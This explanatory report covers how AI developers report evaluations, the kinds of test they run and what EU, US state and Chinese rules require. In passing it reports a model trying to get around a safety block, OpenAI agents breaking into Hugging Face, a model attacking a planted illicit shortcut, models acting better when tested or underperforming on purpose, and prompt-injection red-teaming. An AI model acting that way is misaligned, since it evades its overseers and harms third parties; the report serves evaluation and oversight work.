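# Which AI evaluation results developers should report, and which kinds of test count as evidence

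## Model cards, system cards and the kinds of test they report

An AI evaluation is a test of what an AI system can do, how often it fails, or how it behaves when it has some freedom to choose. AI developers run these tests before releasing a system and publish some of the results, mostly in documents called model cards and system cards. Buyers, researchers and regulators use these documents to judge whether a system is good enough or safe enough for a particular purpose. Laws and official codes require some of this reporting, but developers still decide most of what it includes.

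A model is the trained program that turns an input, such as a question, into an output. A system is the product people use, which includes the model, its instructions, the tools it can call, the filters on its answers and the monitoring around it. One model can be used in many systems, and testing the model alone does not test the whole product.

### How the documents developed

A group mostly at Google proposed the model card and presented it at a conference in January 2019. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) complained that people learned where a model failed by encountering the failures. Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at MIT, had found that commercial face recognition software failed to detect her face. Any documentation that came with such software rarely covered failures of that kind.

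"Model Cards for Model Reporting" proposed a record of one or two pages in nine sections. Under *model details*, the developer gives the model's version, date and type. Under *intended use*, it lists the uses it had in mind and those it advises against. *Factors* covers what might change performance, including groups of people, cameras and lighting. *Metrics* covers the choice of measures and thresholds. The next three sections are *evaluation data*, *training data* and *quantitative analyses*, the last of which gives results separately for each factor and for combinations of factors. The final two are *ethical considerations* and *caveats and recommendations*.

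Mitchell and colleagues filled in two example cards. One was for a program that detects smiles in photographs. Splitting the results by age and gender showed that the program was wrong unusually often when it labelled an older man as smiling, which a single accuracy figure would have hidden. The other was for a classifier of abusive comments. Its first version performed poorly on text containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and a later version did much better, so a card for either version would have misled users of the other. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged that a card's quality depends on the integrity of whoever writes it, and they doubted that anyone could soon standardise cards enough to prevent misleading ones.

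A card for one model does not explain much about a product that contains several. Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) introduced a pilot card for the whole process that ranks posts in an Instagram feed. Meta reasoned that the same image classifier might help flag harmful content in one place and recommend posts in another, so describing the classifier alone would explain neither use.

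OpenAI then used the name "system card" for a rather different document. Its *GPT-4 System Card* accompanied the March 2023 release of GPT-4, a large language model. Such a model learns from huge amounts of text to predict the next word, and its developer then tunes it to follow instructions. OpenAI credited both earlier kinds of card, and followed the earlier system card in covering usage policies, access controls and monitoring as well as the model. But the document dealt mainly with potential harms, including advice on planning attacks, help with weapons, cyberattacks, and the possibility that the model could copy itself and gather resources on its own. It compared an early version of the model that had few safeguards (measures to prevent harm, such as training a model to refuse harmful requests) with the version OpenAI launched.

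Other developers adopted the term "system card". Anthropic used "model card" for its Claude 3 document and "system card" for its Claude 3.7 document. The documents also grew longer. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026), in *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, gathered 22 model and system cards totalling about 476,000 words. The system cards averaged about 30,700 words each.

The documents have grown longer but not more uniform. *AI System Disclosures* (2024), from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, found large differences in what developers disclosed. It contrasts Meta's card for LLaMA, which broke down the training data by source, with the card for LLaMA 2, in which Meta mentioned only a new mix of publicly available data. When a developer leaves out such details, readers cannot tell whether it is withholding them or does not know them.

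### Four documents and their jobs

These labels are used loosely, so it is better to sort the documents by what they describe, as The AI Research Center argues in *Model Cards, System Cards, and Evaluation Reports* (2026). A model card describes a model's intended uses, test results and limits. A system card describes a model together with its safeguards and product setting, and usually appears at release. An evaluation report describes one inquiry, including the question, the exact version tested, the method, the result and the uncertainty. Developers often combine all of this in one long publication, which does no harm as long as readers can tell which model or system each result applies to.

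A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A system card can contain two hundred pages of results without an argument for any conclusion, but the writer of a safety case has to state a conclusion and show how the results lead to it. Critics can then challenge a particular step.

Two Anthropic releases from 2026 show why it matters whether a test measures a model or a product built on it. Claude Fable 5.1, for general use, and Claude Mythos 5.1, for vetted users, had the same underlying model. Fable 5.1 had safeguards that stopped it from performing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5.1 had looser ones. A test of what the underlying model knows about biology is therefore relevant to both products, but a test of how often Fable 5.1 refuses dangerous requests doesn't show how often Mythos 5.1 would.

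The term "Model Report" can also cause confusion because it refers to two different kinds of document. Anthropic (2026) uses it as the heading for short web summaries of its models. In the EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a Model Report is the much fuller document on risks and evaluations that a developer gives to the EU AI Office.

### The kinds of test

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes examples of nearly every kind of test now in use. The most familiar kind is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets testers compare models. On HealthBench, a public benchmark of answers to health questions, GPT-6 Astra scored 58.3 out of 100 and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.0, with scores adjusted for answer length. Such scores depend on elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools, amount of computing and tuning that testers use to bring out a model's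 best performance.

A regression test checks whether a new version fails at things the old version did correctly. OpenAI kept the jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model out of refusing) from earlier rounds of testing and checked that Astra withstood them.

A robustness test checks how a system handles variation that real use would bring, such as spelling mistakes, a blurred photograph or an irrelevant remark in the middle of a question. A stress test makes conditions deliberately harsher than normal to find where the system breaks. For example, OpenAI stress-tests a model with long simulated conversations about self-harm, in which the artificial users are designed to be difficult. OpenAI warns that the resulting error rates do not represent ordinary traffic.

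Bias tests compare how well a system works for different groups of people, or how it treats them. They need disaggregated results, meaning a separate figure for each group, as in the smile detector's card.

Red-teaming means that people or programs deliberately try to make a system behave harmfully or fail. For GPT-4, OpenAI recruited more than 50 outside experts in fields from chemistry to law. For Astra, the security firm Gray Swan planted malicious instructions in material the model would read while working, and estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed 8.5% of the time, against 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The terminology varies. OpenAI reports its jailbreak results under "Robustness", although they come from deliberate attacks. In the GPT-4 card, it said it also used "red teaming" for stress tests, and worried that the loose term could give false assurance.

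A dangerous-capability test measures whether a model could help cause severe harm if its safeguards were absent or failed. The Alignment Research Center, a research organisation, ran an early one on GPT-4 and concluded that the model was probably not yet able to replicate itself and gather resources autonomously. An uplift trial assesses the same risk by measuring how much a model helps people. Experimenters give one group of novices a model's help with a task such as a laboratory procedure, withhold it from another group, and compare how they do. Success in such tests can show that a model has a dangerous capability, but it is harder to show that a model lacks one, because the testers may have failed to elicit it.

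An alignment test checks whether a model behaves as its developer intends when it has the chance to do otherwise. In one OpenAI test, a second model blocks a command as unsafe, and the testers watch what the first model does next. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the block in 5% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, and Astra did so in none. A persistent problem with alignment tests is that a model may behave better than it would elsewhere if it detects signs that it is being tested.

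Real incidents often lead to tests, though they are not tests themselves. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then built an alignment test around the kind of problem the agents had been working on.

### From a claim to a decision

None of these results means much on its own. Someone claims that a system is fit for a purpose. If the claim is true, certain things should be observable, and a tester measures one of them. A reader then infers from the measurement whether the claim holds, and whoever is responsible decides whether to release, buy, restrict or wait. *System Cards and the Public Form of AI Accountability* argues that a system card is stronger when readers can follow more of these steps. The inference from measurement to claim is usually the weakest step and the one developers most often leave out.

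Emergency triage is an initial sorting of patients by priority, under time pressure and with limited information, according to the definition that *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026) adopts. It is a different job from diagnosis. The claim "this assistant is ready for hospital triage" is too vague to test because it leaves out which version of the assistant is meant, whether it can see patients' records, whether a nurse checks its recommendation, and what it is being compared with.

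The most directly relevant results come from triage cases, scored by the direction of the error. Under-triage, which sends a patient to less urgent care than the case needs, can be fatal, while over-triage mostly wastes staff time. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (2026), a benchmark of respiratory cases, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 4.7% of all cases. A hospital should care more about the rate among high-risk cases, which was 8% (4 of 50).

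It should also ask about the mix of cases. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* (2026) reports 89% accuracy for six models, but half of its 50 written cases were emergencies, so sending everybody to the emergency department would have scored 50%. "Ready" also implies a comparison with current practice, which few benchmarks include. Without one, a score may look poor even though it is better than what the hospital has now. *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?* includes this comparison. Nurses triaged 53.1% of patients correctly when measured against physicians' assessments, compared with 76.1% for the older model ChatGPT 4o and 47.0% for Grok 3.

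*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) reports the best-known result in this area. The study stress-tested OpenAI's consumer health tool with 60 written cases, each in 16 variants, for 960 responses in all. The tool under-triaged 52% of emergencies. This figure is less relevant to hospitals than it looks, because it rests on four of the 60 cases, which cover only asthma and a complication of diabetes, and because it concerns people asking for advice at home, not patients at a hospital's front desk. In a supplementary set of textbook emergencies such as stroke, the tool under-triaged none.

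A triage score also depends partly on the answer format. Ramaswamy and colleagues required a single letter from A to D and allowed no clarifying questions. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested six other models on the base versions of the same four emergencies. Under-triage was 17% with the original prompt and 50% when the models answered in free text. Every free-text answer counted as under-triage advised seeing a doctor the same day, which the scoring treated as one level too low. The effect was reversed on an asthma case of their own. GPT-5.2 chose the emergency option in 4 of 25 runs when it had to pick a letter, but recommended emergency care in all 25 when it could write freely. They did not test ChatGPT Health itself, so their results don't show whether it under-triages.

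Other kinds of test fill in parts of the claim:

- Robustness tests matter because patients arrive with relatives. When Ramaswamy and colleagues added a friend or family member who played down the symptoms, recommendations shifted in 13.3% of borderline cases, against 3.3% without.
- Bias tests matter because a hospital cannot choose its patients, and regression tests because the assistant will change after the hospital has bought it.
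- Some alignment tests matter a little. OpenAI checks whether a model admits that its search tool is broken, and a triage assistant that kept quiet about a missing laboratory feed would be dangerous.
- Red-teaming matters if patients might exaggerate to jump the queue, or if outsiders can put text into the records that the assistant reads.

A high score on a medical licensing examination is weak evidence that an AI assistant can triage patients, because the examination measures medical knowledge rather than triage. A test of whether the model could help build a biological weapon provides no evidence of that ability. Written cases cannot show what happens when tired staff see the assistant's advice. To find out, a hospital needs a prospective trial in which staff run the assistant on real arrivals, at first without acting on its advice, and compare its recommendations with what the patients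 turned out to need.

### Recording, supporting and acting

Three questions about a result very often have different answers, though people often treat them as one: whether a developer should record the result, whether it supports the claim, and whether someone has to act on it.

A correction can be worth recording even if it changes no decision. In September 2026 OpenAI found that it had misconfigured its HealthBench runs for Astra, corrected the scores and noted the change in the card's log. The old scores may not have affected anyone's decision, but anyone using them to compare models would have been using wrong numbers. Unflattering and inconclusive results are also worth recording, because if developers leave them out, the remaining results make the system look better than it is.

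How well a result supports a claim depends on how far the result generalizes. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI ran a test that gave models extremely hard hacking problems and included a planted illicit shortcut. GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attack on the shortcut in 55.4% of runs, and Astra did so in none. OpenAI was right to publish Astra's result and to add that it does not show Astra would respect every boundary elsewhere, because the test covered only two planted services in one unusual setting.

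Evidence too weak to support a firm claim can still warrant action. Four written cases are too few to establish that a health tool misses half of all emergencies, but they are enough to justify testing more emergencies before millions of people rely on it, since the test is easy to run and an error could kill. OpenAI reasoned similarly about Astra's hacking ability. Its Preparedness Framework sets a capability threshold called Critical, a level of ability at which OpenAI commits in advance to further safeguards. OpenAI tightened its security controls once it judged that Astra *might* reach that level, and paused internal work that did not yet comply.

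## What laws and official codes require developers to report

OpenAI tightened security around Astra because of a framework it had written, with a threshold it had chosen. Governments have begun to require the largest developers to have such a framework and to report some of the testing they do under it. How much they must report varies widely. A developer that signs the EU's code promises to give the regulator every relevant result, along with samples of the model's raw answers. In California, the same developer can publish a summary. China's standard sets how many questions a service must be tested on and what share it must pass.

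Most of the Western rules cover only disasters, such as attacks with biological weapons or models that escape human control, so a hospital would learn very little from them about a triage assistant. The EU's separate rules for uses of AI that it classes as high-risk do cover ordinary failures, but they do not apply until December 2027.

### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places duties on companies that supply general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task and be built into other companies' products. The heaviest duties concern "systemic risk", meaning the risk of large-scale harm from the abilities of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

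The Code of Practice is a voluntary way to meet these duties. Its rules on systemic risk are in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which independent experts drafted on the assumption that about 5 to 15 developers would be subject to it. A signatory must give the EU AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, a Model Report by the time it puts a model on the market. Five measures set out the contents:

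- Measure 7.1 covers the model itself: how the developer trained it, what it can do, which versions exist, how the developer expects people to use it and how it should behave. The developer must include the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before a user types anything.
- Measure 7.2 covers the decision to release. The developer must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail, and explain whether outsiders influenced the decision.
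- Measure 7.3 covers the evidence: the risks the developer identified, its estimates of them, its test results, and its safeguards with their limitations.
- Measure 7.4 covers outside reports. The developer supplies any available reports from independent evaluators and security reviewers. If no independent evaluator took part, it must justify that.
- Measure 7.5 covers anything about the model that changes the wider picture of risk, such as a more efficient training technique or reasoning that people find harder to read.

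Measure 7.2 makes the Model Report close to a safety case, and Measure 7.3 sets the requirements for test results. The developer must report *all* results of model evaluations that are relevant to understanding the systemic risks. For each evaluation, it must describe the tasks, scoring and elicitation, and compare scores across model versions, test settings and, where applicable, human baselines (people's scores on the same tasks). A model that answers 60% of questions about laboratory faults correctly is much more worrying if experts score 40% than if they score 90%.

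The developer must also compare the model's risk with safeguards in place to its risk when fully elicited. The gap shows how much the case for release depends on the safeguards, and so how much it matters whether anyone can get round them.

A signatory must also provide at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that the AI Office can interpret the results for itself. This check is useful but weak. If a software bug spoiled half the runs in a test, five random samples would include at least one spoiled run about 97% of the time (1 − 0.5^5). If the bug spoiled a tenth of the runs, the chance would fall to 41% (1 − 0.9^5), and the AI Office would need 29 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing one. The AI Office can ask for more samples, which the developer must then supply, but someone has to suspect a problem first.

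The Code also has rules on testing. Every signatory must assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. The Code gives benchmarks, red-teaming and uplift studies as examples of suitable methods, but developers choose which to use. Testers must try at least as hard to elicit the model's abilities as the relevant attackers would, and must guard against a model that deliberately underperforms. If the decision to release a model depends on its safeguards, they must test those safeguards under attack. The Code suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

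Independent evaluators must also test the model, unless the developer searched for qualified ones and found none, or the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process. To count, a model must score no more than negligibly higher than the earlier one on benchmarks of general ability and of the dangerous ability in question, and have no other known difference that would materially raise the risk. This gives developers an incentive to elicit their models' abilities poorly, since lower scores may leave them with less to do. The Code tries to counter this by requiring state-of-the-art benchmarks and a margin for measurement error.

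The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timetable guide that its research service updated in October 2026, points out that only formal European standards create a legal presumption that a developer has complied. Signing the code therefore does not create one, and the Commission has not yet requested such standards for general-purpose models. A developer that has not signed must show in some other way that it meets the Act's requirements.

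The EU's duties on general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since a year later. It can evaluate models, restrict access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office's tone has changed from before August, when the firm found it very cooperative. In the requests, the Office assumed that providers had already drafted their documentation.

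### The AI Act's two annexes

The Act binds developers whether or not they sign the Code. *Article 53* (European Commission) requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation that includes its evaluation results. Providers must give this documentation to the authorities on request, but the public has no right to see it. Some open-source models are exempt from these requirements unless they pose systemic risk.

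Article 53 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to include evaluation results in their technical documentation, and *Annex XI* lists what that documentation must contain. For models below the systemic-risk threshold, the list covers matters such as architecture, training data, computing power and energy use. The closest item to a test is a description of methods for detecting biases in the data. The annex doesn't specify any evaluation results for these models, so a provider could reasonably be unsure how much to report.

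The annex is more specific about models with systemic risk. Their providers must describe their evaluation strategies in detail, including results, criteria, metrics and the method used to identify limitations. Where applicable, they must also describe the measures they took for adversarial testing, such as red-teaming. Because this last item refers to measures, a provider could argue that it does not require them to report how often the attacks succeeded, although the general requirement to report evaluation results probably does.

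Annex IV is quite different, because it applies to AI systems in high-risk uses and not to models as such. The Act's list of these uses includes emergency patient triage. The European Commission's *Annex IV* requires the provider of such a system to document:

- its testing procedures, the data it tested on, and the metrics it used for accuracy, robustness and potentially discriminatory impact;
- the expected overall accuracy, and the accuracy for the specific people or groups on whom the system will be used;
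- why its performance metrics suit this particular system;
- the test logs and all test reports, dated and signed by the people responsible.

The third item would have helped with the urology triage benchmark, whose mix of cases made the models look better than they were. A provider that relied on the benchmark's accuracy figure would have to explain why overall accuracy was the right measure. Because test reports are signed, an investigator also knows whom to ask if one later turns out to be wrong.

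The Act's high-risk rules do not apply yet. The EU postponed them in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation amending the Act, partly because the technical standards that companies need to comply were late. According to the European Parliament, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses on the Act's list, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

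### California, New York and Illinois

California's law on the largest AI models, SB 53, has applied since January 2026. Its reporting rules, in *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, require every "frontier developer" to publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The basic report must give the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and any general restrictions on use, but it need not include any test results.

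A "large" frontier developer must add summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its own safety framework. The developer writes that framework, including the thresholds at which it considers a capability dangerous. The law requires it to publish and comply with the framework.

The section does not specify how long or detailed a summary must be, and it does not require sample sizes, elicitation methods or human baselines. It expressly allows a developer to include the information in a larger document, such as a system card or model card. A company that already publishes a system card therefore does not need to write anything new if the card covers the listed items.

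The ban on false statements strengthens the reporting rules somewhat. A frontier developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. A large frontier developer also may not mislead people about whether it follows its framework. The ban exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. A company would clearly risk violating the ban if it wrote that outside experts had found no dangerous ability in biology when they had found one. The ban does not cover inflated scores in mathematics or customer service, which are unrelated to catastrophic risk, though other laws against deception might. The ban may also lead cautious lawyers to favor publishing fewer details, because the developer would then have fewer statements to defend.

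New York's version is nearly identical on these points. *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026) defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 operations to train, ten times the EU's threshold, and a large developer as one with annual revenue above $500 million. "Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack by a model acting without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's or user's control. This definition excludes harm spread across separate incidents, such as a health chatbot giving bad advice to thousands of people one at a time.

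California requires developers to describe how they "approach" matters such as thresholds and outside assessment, while New York's wording requires them to describe "in detail" how they "handle" these matters. New York also gives oversight to a new office within its Department of Financial Services. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the duties begin on 1 January 2027.

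Illinois has gone further than either. Its governor signed a similar law on 6 July 2026, and *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) notes that it is the first to make large developers hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year. The law uses the same thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion (Illinois General Assembly, *Public Act 104-0538*). Large developers must provide the same four summaries as in California, and can again do so in a system card (Crowell & Moring, *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties on safety frameworks and audits start on 1 January 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

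### The White House accord

There is no comparable federal statute, but SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with the White House in September 2026. In early December they agreed on dates for carrying it out, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

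These commitments concern people and procedures, and do not specify any test or require a company to publish results. They are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. The accord could still affect reporting if the auditors get access to unpublished results and can tell the public what they found, but the published deadlines do not guarantee that.

### China's question counts and pass rates

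China regulates generative AI services, such as public chatbots, much more prescriptively. A provider must carry out a security assessment and submit the results to the authorities when it registers the service. China's cybersecurity standards committee set out the tests in a 2024 document, TC260-003, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, succeeded it in November 2025 and keeps the same approach.

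The 2024 document requires a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks. The risks include political content that the state forbids, discrimination, infringement of people's rights, and inaccurate answers in services such as medical information. Human reviewers check the answers to at least 1,000 random questions, and at least 90% of those answers must be acceptable. The provider repeats the check with keyword filters and again with an automatic classifier, using the same minimum sample and pass rate each time.

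Two further tests concern refusals. The service must refuse at least 95% of a set of at least 300 questions that it should refuse, and may refuse no more than 5% of a set of at least 300 that it should answer. A chatbot that refused everything would pass the first test but fail the second. American and European rules have nothing equivalent, although a model that refuses harmless medical questions can also do harm.

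Regulators can easily check whether a service meets these pass rates, but the rates are less useful as evidence of safety. A service can pass with 100 unacceptable answers in 1,000, however serious those answers are. The provider also builds its own question bank, so it can choose easy wording. The pass rates do not measure whether a model could help a novice make a pathogen or break into a computer network, which are the risks the European and American rules focus on most.

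### What developers may withhold

Developers have good reasons to keep some test results from the public. For example, a full account of how a model helped with a dangerous laboratory procedure could help an attacker. But developers can also use this reason as an excuse to withhold embarrassing results, and the rules address this in two ways.

California lets a developer redact a published document when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe the kind of material it removed and justify the removal, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. New York has copied the rule. The California section does not require the developer to send the full version to anyone.

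Because the law requires only summaries, a developer can often leave a detail out of the summary instead of redacting it. The redaction rule applies to information that a developer removes from a document, so a developer that never included the detail has arguably redacted nothing and has nothing to explain.

Under the EU Code, signatories must give the AI Office the whole Model Report, with no redactions except those national security laws require. They cannot withhold trade secrets, but EU law obliges the Office to keep these confidential. A signatory must publish a summarised version only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk. It can remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken its safeguards, and the Code does not require it to show where it has done so. European officials can therefore see far more than Californian ones, although the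 public may learn more from the Californian document.

A model can also be on sale for three weeks before the AI Office sees the evidence behind the decision to release it. If the Office considers that a developer is acting in good faith, the developer can deliver the full Model Report up to 15 business days late. In the meantime it must supply an interim report with its reasons for release and any changes to the wider risk landscape (Measures 7.2 and 7.5). The interim report does not have to include the test results, which fall under Measure 7.3.

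Some of what governments receive is also kept from the public. Large developers in California must send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using models inside the company. New York requires similar summaries but exempts them from its public-records law, so outsiders will have no right to read them. These summaries may be the most interesting of all, because companies use some of the most capable models internally long before any customer sees them.

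### Too weak, or too heavy?

People who think the rules are too weak object that developers control the evidence. Under the American state laws, the developer chooses the tests, sets the thresholds, judges the results and writes the summary. New York's legislature found that not all developers were providing consistent and sufficient information, but the law it passed in response lets each developer decide what a summary contains, which makes consistency unlikely.

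*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, defends the basic design. Because the companies hold much of the technical expertise, the state trusts them to devise their own risk management and disclose the evidence, and government then checks their claims. The report acknowledges that the checking is underdeveloped. It recommends that California strengthen its capacity for evaluation and ensure that the state receives enough information about serious incidents, without which the state would mostly be trusting the companies' claims.

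Annual audits in Illinois should help. An auditor who checks compliance can establish that a company ran the tests it promised, but not whether those tests were good.

The EU's stronger rules depend on the people who read the reports. A Model Report with every relevant result is worth little if nobody has time to notice that the tests did too little to elicit the model's capabilities. The chairs who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter warned that the AI Office needed many more skilled staff, and wanted 100 people in its AI safety unit.

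Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, makes the opposite complaint, that the AI Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems for what it achieves. She considers the 2026 amendments mostly cosmetic and says they only gave the EU more time. The history of the standards gives her some support. European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk AI, on quality management. Companies still have no official answer on what counts as adequate robustness testing.

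The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) takes a middle position, treating mandatory transparency as the right starting point because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. The bank of 2,000 questions about unacceptable content in China's standard, for example, will not reveal a new ability to find software flaws. Developers also face the cost of complying with several states' laws. Levi and colleagues describe an emerging patchwork of laws, while Davis Wright Tremaine considers the three laws similar enough to amount to a national standard in practice. The second description is more accurate for the contents of transparency reports, but the laws differ more on audits and oversight.

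The Code's chairs asked for a stronger regulator. They also warned that the threshold of 10^25 operations could soon cover hundreds of models, although they had written the rules for a handful of developers.

The complaint about burden is much more convincing against Annex IV than against the state laws. Annex IV requires a large file from every provider of a high-risk system, including small firms. SB 53 requires some of the richest companies in the world to summarize tests they already run, in a document most of them already publish, which hardly seems burdensome. The complaint about weakness fits the state laws well, because a rule that companies can meet with their existing practices will not improve those practices much.

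### Which tests the rules name

The table shows where each rule names a type of test or calls for its results. A dash means the rule does not name that type of test, though a developer might still report it under a general heading. The White House accord has no column because its published deadlines do not mention any type of test.

No rule mentions regression tests or stress tests by name. The closest provisions are the Code's comparison of scores across model versions and Annex IV's requirement for test reports on changes the provider planned in advance. Only Annex IV requires robustness metrics and accuracy by group, and it does not yet apply. Narrower laws fill some of these gaps. New York City's law on automated hiring tools requires results by group, and US rules cover planned changes to medical devices.

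| Type of test | EU Code of Practice | AI Act, Annex XI (systemic risk) | AI Act, Annex IV (from December 2027) | California, New York, Illinois | China's standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | Named as one possible method | Evaluation results and metrics | Accuracy metrics | – | Question counts and pass rates |
| Regression tests | – | – | – | – | – |
| Robustness tests | – | – | Robustness metrics | – | – |
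| Stress tests | – | – | – | – | – |
| Bias tests | Only where bias contributes to a systemic risk | Methods for detecting bias in data | Discriminatory impact, accuracy by group | – | Questions on discriminatory content |
| Red-teaming and safeguard tests | Both, including safeguards under attack | Description of adversarial testing, where applicable | – | – | Refusal rates |
| Dangerous-capability tests | Required for the named risks | – | – | Summary of catastrophic-risk assessments, method left open | – |
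| Uplift trials | Named as one possible method | – | – | – | – |
| Alignment tests | Tests of a model's tendencies, including for loss of control | – | – | Only within catastrophic-risk assessments | – |
| Real incidents | Separate incident reports | – | Plan for monitoring after release | Separate incident reports | – |

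## Benchmark scores and the details that make them readable

A law can require developers to report evaluation results without specifying what a result must contain. If a developer reports only that "our model scored 60% on a test of laboratory troubleshooting", a reader can't do much with the score. The reader also needs to know how many questions the test had, who marked the answers, how hard the testers tried to get good answers from the model, and what score would have worried the testers.

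### How tasks become a score

Every evaluation needs tasks, a way to check what the system does with them, and a score (Ghosh, 2026, *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation*). In a benchmark, the tester puts each task (an "item") into a prompt, sends it to the model under certain settings and collects the answer. A person, a program or another AI model then marks the answer against a key or a rubric (a list of what a good answer must contain). The score is usually the share of items the model got right.

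Testers make choices at every step, and each choice can change the score. The prompt may include worked examples or none. The model may have web search, or scaffolding, which is software that lets it work through a task in several steps. Its computing budget for reasoning before it answers may be small or large. The company hosting the model can also affect the score, because some hosts compress a model or limit how much text it can read at once. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies that test AI, warns in its *Best Practice* (2026) that different hosts may serve the same model with materially different abilities.

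*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) gives an invented example of how much the test set-up can change a score. A model scores 47.3% in the standard set-up, 52.6% with more scaffolding, and 63.7% when the testers also extend its budget and keep the best of five answers.

The number of attempts can affect a score more than any other detail. A model that solves a problem 30% of the time has about a 97% chance of solving it at least once in ten independent attempts (1 − 0.7^10). Testers call this kind of score pass@10. It is a fair measure of the help a hacker would get, since a hacker can run ten programs and see which one works, but a poor measure for a novice in a laboratory, who may need weeks to try each protocol and cannot tell which of ten answers is right. If the claim is about reliability, repeated attempts lower the score, because every attempt must succeed. An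 assistant that handles a task correctly 90% of the time will get ten in a row right only about 35% of the time (0.9^10).

A model has no single true score on a benchmark. The right set-up depends on the claim the score is meant to support, and readers need to know which set-up the tester chose.

### What STREAM requires

STREAM is a standard for reporting benchmark results in system cards and similar documents. McCaslin and colleagues drafted it and revised it after consulting 23 experts from governments, civil society, universities and AI companies. It has 28 criteria in six groups, and a report earns a full point, half a point or nothing on each.

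McCaslin and colleagues wrote this first version for benchmarks of chemical and biological abilities, though they think much of it would apply to fields such as cybersecurity. They do not consider it sufficient for red-teaming or uplift trials. It grades only the reporting, so a developer that ran a badly flawed test can earn full marks by describing the test fully. McCaslin and colleagues warn readers not to use the grade to judge whether a model is safe.

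As a running example, suppose the troubleshooting benchmark has 200 questions, the model answered 120 correctly, and the developer thinks it should start to worry at a score of 65%.

#### Threat relevance

The developer must name the ability it is testing and the kind of attacker and weapon it has in mind, and give a sample question. It must also explain which scores would show that the model has the ability and which would show that it lacks it. For full credit, it must disclose whether it set those scores before or after running the test. Otherwise, a developer could see a score of 60% and then decide that only 70% would be alarming.

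McCaslin and colleagues wrote an example in which a developer treats a score below 60%, the level of science undergraduates, as strong evidence that the model lacks expert troubleshooting skill. The test is multiple-choice and probably much easier than helping in a real laboratory, so a model that fails it would very likely fail at the real task. For the same reason, a score above 60% is only weak evidence of danger. Many benchmarks give stronger evidence in one direction than the other, and readers can't tell from the score alone which direction that is.

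#### Construction and grading

These nine criteria cover the number of questions, the answer format, the origin of the answer key and the marking. Format matters because a model guessing at random on four-option questions will score about 25%. OpenAI once changed ProtocolQA, an outside benchmark on laboratory protocols, from multiple-choice to open-ended questions to make it harder and more realistic. The change may well have improved the test, but scores from the two versions are not comparable, and a reader who missed the change would not know that.

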